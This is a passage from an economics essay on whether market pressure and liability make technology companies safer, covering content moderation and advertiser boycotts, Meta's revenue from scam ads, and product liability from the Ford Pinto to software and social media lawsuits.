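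WhatsApp's encryption has two advantages that Facebook's promise about cookies lacked. People understand what it means for a company to read their messages, and they can install another messaging app without deleting WhatsApp. These advantages give Meta a reason to keep the encryption, but only a modest one, because most people stayed with WhatsApp in 2021.

Apple's incentives may also change. Its sales of services, which include advertising and the payments from Google, passed $100 billion in the year to September 2025. In December 2025 it announced that it would show more advertisements in App Store search results in 2026. Apple can sell these advertisements based on what someone is searching for, as DuckDuckGo does. If it wanted to charge more by using what it knows about its customers, its privacy promise would start to cost it money.

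## Do advertisers and users make content moderation pay?

Advertising money gave Facebook and Google a reason to retreat on privacy, but it can also push a platform toward safety through content moderation, which means removing, hiding or restricting posts that break the platform's rules. Few companies want their advertisements to run beside a terrorist's video, and the advertising industry calls protection from such placements *brand safety*.

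Most social networks charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers, so moderation pays only if it protects more advertising revenue than it costs. The costs are moderators, software, and any revenue lost if people spend less time on a site once it has removed posts they enjoyed or couldn't resist reading.

Suppose a platform sells $100 million of advertising a year. Removing abusive posts would cost it $2 million a year and reduce the number of ads people see by 6%. If ad prices stayed the same, its annual profit would fall by $8 million. It would break even only if advertisers paid about 8.5% more per ad to appear on a cleaner site.

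### When advertisers and users want different things

*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) models this trade-off formally. In the model, a platform chooses what to charge for ads and how much unsafe content to remove. Unsafe content is material that isn't clearly illegal but could embarrass an advertiser. Removing it makes the platform more attractive to advertisers (the brand-safety effect) and changes the size of the audience (the eyeball effect). Both effects favor moderation if users dislike the unsafe content, but if users like it, removing it attracts advertisers while shrinking the audience.

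In the simplest version of the model, stricter moderation attracts more advertising when:

λ > r × φ

Here λ is what an advertiser loses by appearing on a platform full of unsafe content, r is what it would gain by reaching the whole potential audience, and φ is roughly the extra share of that audience that the unsafe content attracts. If reaching everyone is worth $1 million to a shoe company, and unsafe posts attract an extra 5% of people, the extra audience is worth $50,000. If appearing on a platform with those posts would do $80,000 of damage to the company's reputation, the company prefers a cleaner platform. If the damage would be only $30,000, the company prefers the larger audience, and the platform does best to remove nothing.

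More pressure from advertisers doesn't always produce more moderation. In the model, if moderation is expensive and advertisers are already very sensitive to unsafe content, a further rise in their sensitivity leads the platform to moderate less and charge less for its ads. When two platforms compete harder for users, both also tend to relax their rules. This second result depends on the assumption that each user picks one platform while advertisers can buy space on both, which makes users harder to win than advertisers.

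### What happened when toxic posts disappeared

Asking users is an unreliable way to learn whether they like unsafe content, since most people say they dislike abuse. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) observed people's behavior instead. In July 2022 they recruited 742 Americans, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension, and didn't mention toxicity in the recruitment materials.

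The extension gave each post, comment and reply on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube a toxicity score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that about three people in ten would call the text toxic, meaning rude and disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. Over the next six weeks, it hid everything scoring above 0.3 for 391 participants, usually in under half a second, and hid nothing for the other 351. It hid about 7% of posts and comments and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

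| Change after hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | down 9% | no clear change | down 7% |
| Ads seen per day | down 27% | down 6% | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | down 30% | down 25% | not reported |

To earn as much as before from these users, Facebook would have had to charge about 37% more for each ad, and Twitter about 6% more. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social networks such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. So a platform that moderates content may lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't.

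People can spend more time on a site without liking what they find there. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though people rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar harmless one. Toxic posts seem to make people curious, and the platform earns money from that curiosity whether or not people like what they read.

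The experiment probably doesn't show what would happen if a platform hid toxic posts from everyone. The participants used social media heavily on desktop computers, and six weeks is too short to measure whether abuse eventually drives people away. Users also became less toxic themselves, which suggests that the benefits would grow if everyone saw fewer toxic posts. The 27% figure for Facebook is the least certain, because it relies on an AI model to identify which posts were ads.

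Results from other experiments differ on how much users respond. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which describes a large experiment in India, reports a result similar to the browser study's and attributes the fall in toxic sharing more to people viewing fewer posts than to a change in what they chose to share. By contrast, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, in which filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved. On that evidence, moderation wouldn't have lost Nextdoor much attention, but it wouldn't have gained any either. None of the three experiments gives a platform reason to expect users to reward it for removing abuse, at least in the short run, so if moderation pays, most of the money has to come from advertisers.

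### YouTube and Facebook under pressure

Advertisers first used their power on a large scale in March 2017, after *The Times* of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos on YouTube. More than 250 companies and organizations, including AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and the British government, stopped advertising there. YouTube responded by removing ads from many small channels and giving advertisers more control over where their ads appeared. Google, which owns YouTube, promised to have more than 10,000 people working to address harmful content in 2018.

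YouTube's advertising revenue rose 37%, from $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018. The boycott had little visible effect on this growth, but it changed the company's behavior. In February 2019 Disney and Nestlé paused their ads after a video blogger showed that pedophiles were leaving comments under videos of children. Within about a week YouTube had turned off comments on most such videos.

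If each of the 10,000 people cost Google $50,000 a year, which is only a guess, the extra moderation cost $500 million a year. To cover that, YouTube would have needed to protect over $1 billion of advertising, or about a tenth of its 2018 total, because it passes on more than half of the revenue from most ads to the people who make the videos. Brands like AT&T could plausibly have withdrawn that much if the scandals had continued. But much of YouTube's response protected advertisers more than viewers. A company can take the ads off a hateful video and leave the video up, which repairs the brand's reputation while losing little of the audience's attention.

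The Facebook boycott of July 2020 was larger and achieved less. Civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising for a month because of hate speech and misinformation on the site. More than 1,000 agreed, among them Coca-Cola, Starbucks and Unilever. Facebook's revenue for July to September was $21.5 billion, 22% more than a year earlier.

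Facebook made some concessions. It began labeling politicians' rule-breaking posts that it chose to leave up, agreed to an outside audit of its brand-safety controls, and banned Holocaust denial that October. But Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, reportedly told employees that the company wouldn't change its policies over a threat to a small percentage of its revenue, and that the advertisers would soon be back.

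### Why large advertisers have more power on small platforms

Zuckerberg was right that the boycott threatened only a small percentage of Facebook's revenue. Facebook had over 9 million advertisers, and the 100 largest brought in only 16% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020. If all 100 had left for all of July and nobody had replaced them, Facebook would have lost about 5% of a quarter's revenue. The same boycott would have cost 20% on a platform that got 60% of its revenue from its 100 largest advertisers.

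Facebook also sells its ads by auction, so other buyers replace the ones who leave. Suppose three companies bid $5.00, $4.90 and $4.80 for a space, and the winner pays roughly the second-highest bid. If the highest bidder joins a boycott, the price falls from $4.90 to $4.80. On a smaller platform the bids might be $5, $3 and $1, and the same departure would cut the price from $3 to $1.

Large and small advertisers also want different things. Coca-Cola buys ads partly to make people feel good about Coca-Cola, so an ad beside a racist post may harm the company. A florist who finds half of her customers through Facebook buys ads to sell flowers next week. Newspapers are unlikely to report where her ad appeared, and she would lose those customers if she left. She is therefore a poor ally for anyone who wants stricter moderation.

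Twitter said in early 2021 that about 85% of its advertising revenue came from brand advertising, the kind that Coca-Cola buys. It was therefore much more exposed than Facebook to losing brand advertisers when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

### How X lost most of its advertising

Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's employees within days of buying the company. He also restored many banned accounts and later renamed the company X. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, told its clients that Twitter was high-risk. In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Apple, Disney, IBM and others stopped advertising on X, and Musk publicly told departing advertisers, in obscene terms, that he didn't want them back.

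X stopped publishing its accounts when Musk took it private. But it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to disclose some of X's figures. In the table, the figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the summary in Ground News' *SpaceX filing*, and those for 2021 and 2026 come from Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026).

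| Period | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion |
| 2023 | $2.3 billion |
| 2024 | $1.7 billion |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $870 million |
| First half of 2026 | $710 million |

X's ad revenue recovered slightly in 2025 but then fell again. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $367 million, about a third of the $1.08 billion Twitter earned from ads in the same quarter of 2022. SpaceX blamed part of the latest fall on a move to a new advertising system, but Techdirt points out that the company's finance chief also credited that system with a slight improvement since the previous quarter.

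X's yearly advertising revenue fell by $2.8 billion between 2021 and 2024. Cutting moderators could not have saved that much. Twitter had about 7,500 employees before the takeover, and if each cost $250,000 a year, dismissing all of them would have saved less than $2 billion a year.

X is therefore the best evidence that a platform can lose a lot of money by neglecting brand safety, but it is weaker evidence about moderation, because Musk also insulted the advertisers, dismissed many of the people who sold ads to them, and posted some of the offending material himself. A less provocative owner might have relaxed the same rules and lost far less. Advertisers seldom know which posts appear next to their ads, so they may also have been reacting more to news stories than to what X showed its users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research finding that advertisers are unaware of misinformation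 near their ads. They also report that the average price of 1,000 ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. If those prices are representative, the advertisers who stayed were paying at least as much per view by 2024 as they had before, and X was losing revenue because it sold far fewer ads.

### Can advertisers still act together?

Advertisers, like most people, can't judge a platform's safety for themselves, so they used to rely on specialists. Agencies such as GroupM advised hundreds of clients. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which the World Federation of Advertisers set up in 2019, gave advertisers and platforms common definitions of harmful content. Like the browser makers that ended DigiNotar's business, these bodies had expertise and could move many customers together.

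In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging they had organized an illegal boycott. The alliance closed within days, saying it couldn't afford to fight the suit. X later added Nestlé, Lego, Shell and others to the case, and Unilever settled, according to Fortune (2026). MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) reports that the federation also settled and agreed never to organize such an alliance again.

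The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of coordination. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom didn't steer clients' money away from publishers because of their political views. Individual clients can still decide where to advertise, and Omnicom can follow their instructions.

One reasonable argument for such limits is that a group that controls enough advertising to make a platform remove racist posts could also make it remove unpopular political opinions, and nobody elected the group. But the limits weaken one of the few commercial pressures for moderation. A single company that leaves X loses whatever sales its ads would have made and has almost no effect on X's rules. The lawsuit also made leaving riskier. Some advertisers may have returned in 2025 to avoid being sued, or to stay on good terms with Musk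 while he was advising President Trump, rather than because they thought X had become safer.

X's advertisers now have less influence over its owner, SpaceX. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX earned $7.6 billion from AI in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 20 times what X had earned from advertising in the previous quarter. SpaceX would lose only a small share of its revenue even if every advertiser left X over another scandal like the one over sexual images that people made with X's chatbot, Grok.

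### What Meta gave up in 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its US program of paying independent organizations to check facts. It replaced the program with notes written by users, an idea it took from X. It also relaxed its rules on what people may say about immigration and gender, and stopped searching automatically for milder violations. Zuckerberg said that the old system had made too many mistakes and removed too much legitimate speech.

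This time there was no large boycott. Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025. Much of the increase came from better AI for choosing ads, so the figures can't show that the new rules helped, only that Meta could moderate less without a noticeable loss. Meta had kept the brand-safety tools that let advertisers avoid certain kinds of post, and had promised advertisers to keep investing in the tools.

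The case is complicated because Meta may have made the change to please the incoming government rather than its customers. Donald Trump, who had accused the company of censorship, returned to the presidency two weeks later. Meta reported about half as many mistaken removals in the United States in early 2025, along with a small rise in bullying and violent content on Facebook. Fewer mistaken removals left some users better off, but the record doesn't show what the average user would have preferred.

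### When the harmful content is the advertising

Advertisers may press a platform to remove hateful posts, but they can't be expected to press it to remove fraudulent ads that they placed themselves. In late 2025 Reuters published a series of articles based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles, which won the prize for beat reporting.

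According to the documents, Meta estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed people 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Advertisers it suspected but did not ban had to pay more to win an ad auction, which discouraged some scammers and made the rest more profitable for Meta.

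According to a February 2025 document, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to reduce the company's revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million, in the first half of the year. If 10% of revenue came from prohibited ads, the team could have removed only about 1.5% of them within that limit. The limit also included revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

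The documents also compared the revenue with the likely penalties. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. According to one document, that revenue would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Showing one more ad costs Meta very little, so nearly all of the revenue was profit. On these figures, the expected fines gave Meta little financial reason to stop running scam ads.

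Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but didn't provide it. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 and had cut users' reports of such ads by 58% in 18 months. The documents support him in part, since they include a target of reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

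Yet other documents show how far revenue determined the pace of Meta's enforcement. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from prohibited ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of these ads, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

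Meta took some scams more seriously than others. In 2022 it told its staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or famous brands, because those could upset public figures and legitimate advertisers. Ordinary victims had much less influence. Meta's safety staff estimated that in 2023 the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports from users about scammers who had messaged them.

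### What would make Meta check its advertisers?

Meta knew that one remedy was to check the identity of everyone who buys an ad. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion a year at the 2024 level. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had covered more than 90% of them by 2025.

So Google kept a costly safety practice for years while its largest competitor did less, as a company could if the practice paid. However, Google was rich enough to keep it even at a loss, and it mostly sells ads beside search results, where a fraudulent shop may damage people's trust in the search itself. Google's example put some pressure on Meta. In November 2024, Meta's staff wrote that Google's policy was changing what regulators expected, and they planned to announce universal verification in 2025. Meta's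 leaders then canceled the announcement, but the documents don't include their reasons.

Google's example had not led Meta to verify all its advertisers, but Taiwan required platforms to do so and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta complied before the deadline. The Taiwanese government says investment scam ads have since fallen by 96%, though it had also introduced other measures, including its own AI system for finding scam ads.

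But Meta's software then showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries. According to an internal analysis, Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and the harm moved to those countries too. A penalty has to cover every market, just as it has to cover every competitor, or a company can move the harm to where it costs the company less.

The reports led to more pressure on Meta. In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued the company, accusing it of knowingly profiting from scams, which Meta denies, and the European Commission asked it to explain how it manages scams. In March 2026 Meta said that it would expand verification, so that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. This is a substantial change, because Meta had planned to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Still, the remaining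 10% would be about $20 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue, so fraudulent ads could still bring in a lot of money.

### Has a friendlier site helped Pinterest?

Pinterest, where people collect pictures of recipes, clothes, furniture and the like, says strict moderation has been good for its business. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, argues that an AI system trained only to keep people watching will show them whatever provokes them. Pinterest says it gives more weight to deliberate choices, such as saving a picture for later. It has refused political ads since 2018, and in 2021 it banned all ads for weight loss.

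Pinterest's results are respectable. Its revenue rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to about $4.2 billion in 2025, and it passed 600 million monthly users. The ban on weight-loss ads is the most persuasive part of its case, because Pinterest gave up paying customers that other platforms still accepted, and no law required it to.

But Pinterest hasn't always been as safe as its advertising suggests. In 2022 a British coroner found that material on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of content about self-harm. A Pinterest executive told the inquest that the site hadn't been safe when she used it.

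Strict moderation also hurts Pinterest's business less than it would hurt X's. Few people visit Pinterest to argue about politics, so removing abuse takes away little of what its users came for. In terms of Madio and Quinn's model, Pinterest's users and advertisers want much the same thing. Shops like to advertise to people who are already planning a kitchen. Pinterest's recent growth owes much to better shopping tools and an agreement to show ads from Amazon.

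Pinterest's success doesn't put much pressure on its larger competitors either. In 2025 it earned about $7 for each person who used it in a typical month, while Meta earned over $55 for each person who used one of its apps on a typical day. The measures differ, and Meta has more to sell, but a Meta executive comparing the two companies would find no commercial reason to copy Pinterest.

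## Does the threat of lawsuits make safety profitable?

Companies seldom lose much revenue from users or advertisers over the harm they do, but a court can order them to pay damages. A company that expects this has a financial reason to prevent harm, even if its customers would never notice the difference. American carmakers have faced the threat of lawsuits for decades, and their record is the best guide to what the threat achieves. Software companies have mostly escaped it, though that began to change in 2026.

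### How product liability works

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm done by defective products. Each American state has its own version, but the main ideas are much the same.

The oldest is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand, deciding who should pay for a barge that had broken loose and sunk, put the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

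B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a company sells 100,000 power saws a year, and a better guard would cost $20 a saw, or $2 million a year. If the guard would prevent 30 injuries a year that cost the victims $100,000 each, it would save $3 million, so the company is negligent if it leaves the guard off.

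Under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. In 1963 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to the maker of a home workshop tool, after a piece of wood flew out of the machine and hit its owner in the head. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a single item, such as a saw with a cracked blade, while a design defect affects every item made to that design. Most American courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have been safer at an acceptable cost, so they again apply something close to Hand's formula. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

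Damages normally compensate the victim. But many victims never sue, and some who sue can't prove their case. If only half the injured saw users win compensation, the company pays $1.5 million a year for injuries that a $2 million guard would have prevented, so it saves money by leaving the guard off. Punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct, can make up the difference. Doubling each award would bring the company's bill back to $3 million. But if only one victim in 20 wins, each award would have to be 20 times the loss, and since 2003 the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

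### Do lawsuits add anything to market pressure?

Lawsuits are an expensive way to encourage care. According to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to get one dollar to a victim. At that rate, paying the injured saw users their $3 million would take at least another $3 million in legal expenses.

Polinsky and Shavell think this is often a bad bargain, because other pressures already make companies careful. A company that injures its customers loses sales, and many products have to meet safety regulations. The studies they reviewed hadn't found that lawsuits made products significantly safer than these pressures already did. Many victims also have insurance that covers some of their losses. They think the case for liability is weakest for widely sold products, because regulators and customers tend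 to know more about the dangers of those products.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence fell far short of proving the point, and that the skeptics had ignored several other benefits of liability. They are right about the evidence. Every carmaker in the United States faces lawsuits, so researchers have no similar carmakers that don't face them for comparison, and could easily miss an effect. Lawsuits also support the pressures that the skeptics rely on. Customers and regulators can react only to dangers they know about, and a court can make a company hand over internal documents that can reveal those dangers.

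In a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell maintained that the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits for many products. But they had already accepted that liability may be worth having where market forces and regulation are weak. Business software fits that description well, since buyers can't judge its security and find it hard to switch. The skeptics' reasoning therefore supports liability more strongly for business software than for cars, yet courts have made software companies pay far less often than carmakers.

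### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto is the best-known case of a company apparently deciding that safety didn't pay. It was a small, cheap car that Ford launched in 1970, with the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could split it open. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an article about a Ford memo that contained this calculation:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
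|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of safer fuel systems** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, shows that Ford wrote the memo for the federal car safety regulator, to argue against a proposed standard, when the Pinto was already on sale. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in cars that rolled over, not cars hit from behind. Its 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales of cars and light trucks by the whole industry, and its $200,000 per death was based on the regulator's estimate of the cost to society, not on what Ford expected to pay in court. Many people had wrongly concluded that Ford compared the cost of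 fixing the Pinto with the cost of paying its victims, and chose not to fix it. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for a small car, although its record in rear-end fires was worse.

At a California trial over the Ford Pinto, witnesses described several improvements to the fuel system that would each have cost less than $10 a car. In 1978 the jury awarded Richard Grimshaw, who was badly burned in a Pinto at 13, about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. A $10 improvement to the more than 2 million Pintos that Ford built before 1977 would have cost over $20 million, so the reduced award alone would not have made the improvement pay. But Ford also faced other lawsuits, years of bad publicity, and a recall of 1.5 million cars.

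The memo's result depends heavily on the dollar value it assigns to a life. If the values for deaths and injuries rise in the same proportion, the safer fuel systems become worth their cost at about $570,000 a life, or very roughly $4.5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued a life at more than $13 million.

Schwartz observed that Hand's formula and the usual test for a design defect both weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, but jurors are appalled when they learn that a company has done the same. Kip Viscusi tested this with mock jurors in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) and found that they were inclined to punish companies for making such a calculation. A company that expects this reaction may become more careful, or it may stop writing the calculations down.

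### How safety came to sell cars

For decades, American car executives believed that safety didn't sell. Their favorite evidence was Ford's 1956 advertising campaign for safer steering wheels, stronger door latches and optional seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, but it had also done so the year before, and the whole market shrank in 1956, so the campaign may not have been to blame.

General Motors' experience with airbags is better evidence for the executives' view. The company offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000 of them. Few drivers had heard of airbags, and buyers had no simple way to learn how much safer an airbag would make a car.

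In 1979 the federal regulator began publishing the results of crash tests that were tougher than the legal standard, and in the 1990s it turned them into star ratings. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began publishing ratings from a different crash test. Insurers fund the institute, and they have a direct interest in such tests because they pay for the injuries. The published results let buyers compare the safety of cars without relying on carmakers' claims, and a company with a bad rating knew that its customers could see its competitors' better ones.

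The government also applied the same safety requirements to all carmakers. A rule issued in 1984 gradually required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, who had long opposed airbags, then made them standard in Chrysler's American-built cars and boasted about them in advertisements. A 1991 law required front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The regulator estimates that front airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

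Carmakers then went further than the law required. Most fitted side airbags well before a federal rule effectively called for them, largely because cars without them did badly in the insurers' side-impact test. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars it tested did well. Carmakers redesigned their cars to pass, although no law required it. This is one of the clearest cases of companies competing to be safer, and it required an independent tester and buyers whose own safety was at stake.

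Pedestrians haven't benefited in the same way. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022. Phones, road design and alcohol contributed, as did the tall, blunt fronts of popular trucks and SUVs. The insurers' institute found in 2023 that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low vehicles with sloping fronts. For most of that period the government's star ratings didn't cover pedestrian safety, so buyers who chose the truck with the most stars were choosing protection for the people inside it.

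Liability may also discourage a safety device that creates a new danger. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts find unfamiliar risks harder to assess, so a company may hesitate to sell a novel product even if it is safer overall. Early airbags raised this problem because they killed some children and small adults in minor crashes. The victims' families knew whom to sue, but most people saved by an airbag couldn't tell that they would otherwise have died. A legal requirement to fit airbags made the risk of lawsuits easier for a carmaker to accept, since its rivals had to take it too.

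### Do recalls cost more than the repairs?

If customers punish unsafe cars, a carmaker should lose more from a recall than it spends on repairs. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used an event study to measure how share prices reacted to recalls of cars and drugs. They found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products. Shares in competing companies also fell, as one would expect if the news damaged the whole industry's reputation.

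The result for cars didn't hold up well. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the same recalls, corrected what they considered mistakes in the data, and found little evidence that car recalls affected share prices. Brad Barber and Masako Darrough (1996) then studied American and Japanese carmakers over two decades and did find losses. The studies probably disagree because a typical recall has an effect too small to measure reliably, since most recalls are for minor faults and every carmaker has them. Even when shareholders lose more than the cost of repairs, some of the difference may reflect expected lawsuits rather than lost trust.

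### Why software largely escaped

Three legal obstacles have protected software companies. The first is the license, which usually says that customers accept the software "as is" and limits any claim to what they paid for it. The American construction company M.A. Mortenson sued after a bug in its bidding software made its bid for a job $1.95 million too low. The software's maker had already sent a fix for the bug to some other customers. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State nevertheless enforced the license, so Mortenson could recover no more than the price of the software. Delta's $500 million claim against CrowdStrike faces a similar argument.

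The second obstacle is the economic loss rule. Someone who suffers only a financial loss from a defective product generally can't sue under product liability law and has to rely on the contract. Faulty software more often loses data, stops a business from working or makes theft possible than injures someone. The rule doesn't protect software makers when their products do cause physical injury. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

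Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gives online platforms another defense. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a user posts a dangerous challenge and a child is hurt copying it, the family can sue the user but usually not the platform.

Lawyers eventually found a way to challenge the Section 230 defense by suing over a product's design instead of its users' posts. Snapchat once had a filter that let people display their speed on a photo. After three young men died in a car that had been going over 100 miles an hour, two of the families argued that the filter had encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 didn't block their claim, because Snap had designed the filter itself.

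### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It exempts free, open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

The directive imposes strict liability, and a company can't use its license terms to avoid it. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property, and the loss of personal data files. A product can be defective because its maker failed to supply a security update, which matters a great deal in an industry that often sells products before fixing their flaws. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a product is so complicated that the victim would struggle to prove a defect,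 a court can presume one when it seems likely.

But only individuals can claim, and only for the kinds of harm on that list. A company that loses millions because an update crashes its computers can't claim under the directive, and neither can someone whose only complaint is that hackers read their email. Most of the damage in the Microsoft, SolarWinds and CrowdStrike cases was of those two kinds. The directive will probably change medical apps, home devices and consumer AI products more than business software.

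### Social media on trial

The largest test of design claims so far concerns children's use of social media. Thousands of American families, school districts and local governments have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, arguing that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll encourage compulsive use and harm young people's mental health. The companies deny this.

In the first case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles in March 2026, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and that both companies had appealed by mid-July. No second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. The next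 plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, and Snap, the last defendant in the planned second trial, settled in November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

New Mexico brought its own case against Meta over child safety. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the harm its apps did, and in August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The $567 million is to pay for treatment and prevention. The judge also told Meta to get better at identifying children under 13, but did not order it to change its algorithms, partly because of Section 230, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

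Nearly all the other states settled with Meta on August 26, about a week after four of them went to trial against it in Oakland. Meta guaranteed them $12 billion and may have to pay about $5 billion more. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

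In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That case was about consumer protection rather than defective design, and Meta plans to appeal. At Meta's 2025 rate of revenue, about $201 billion a year, it would take this long to bring in each sum:

| Case | Sum | Time to bring in the money |
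|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, shared with YouTube | $6 million | 16 minutes |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | Under 2 days |
| Settlement with the states, guaranteed part | $12 billion | 22 days |
| Settlement with the states, maximum | $17.1 billion | 31 days |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 45 days |

Meta's shares rose 2% on the day of the $25 billion order (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The rise doesn't prove that investors thought the penalty was trivial, because they may have expected an appeal court to reduce it, and Meta was due to report its earnings that evening.

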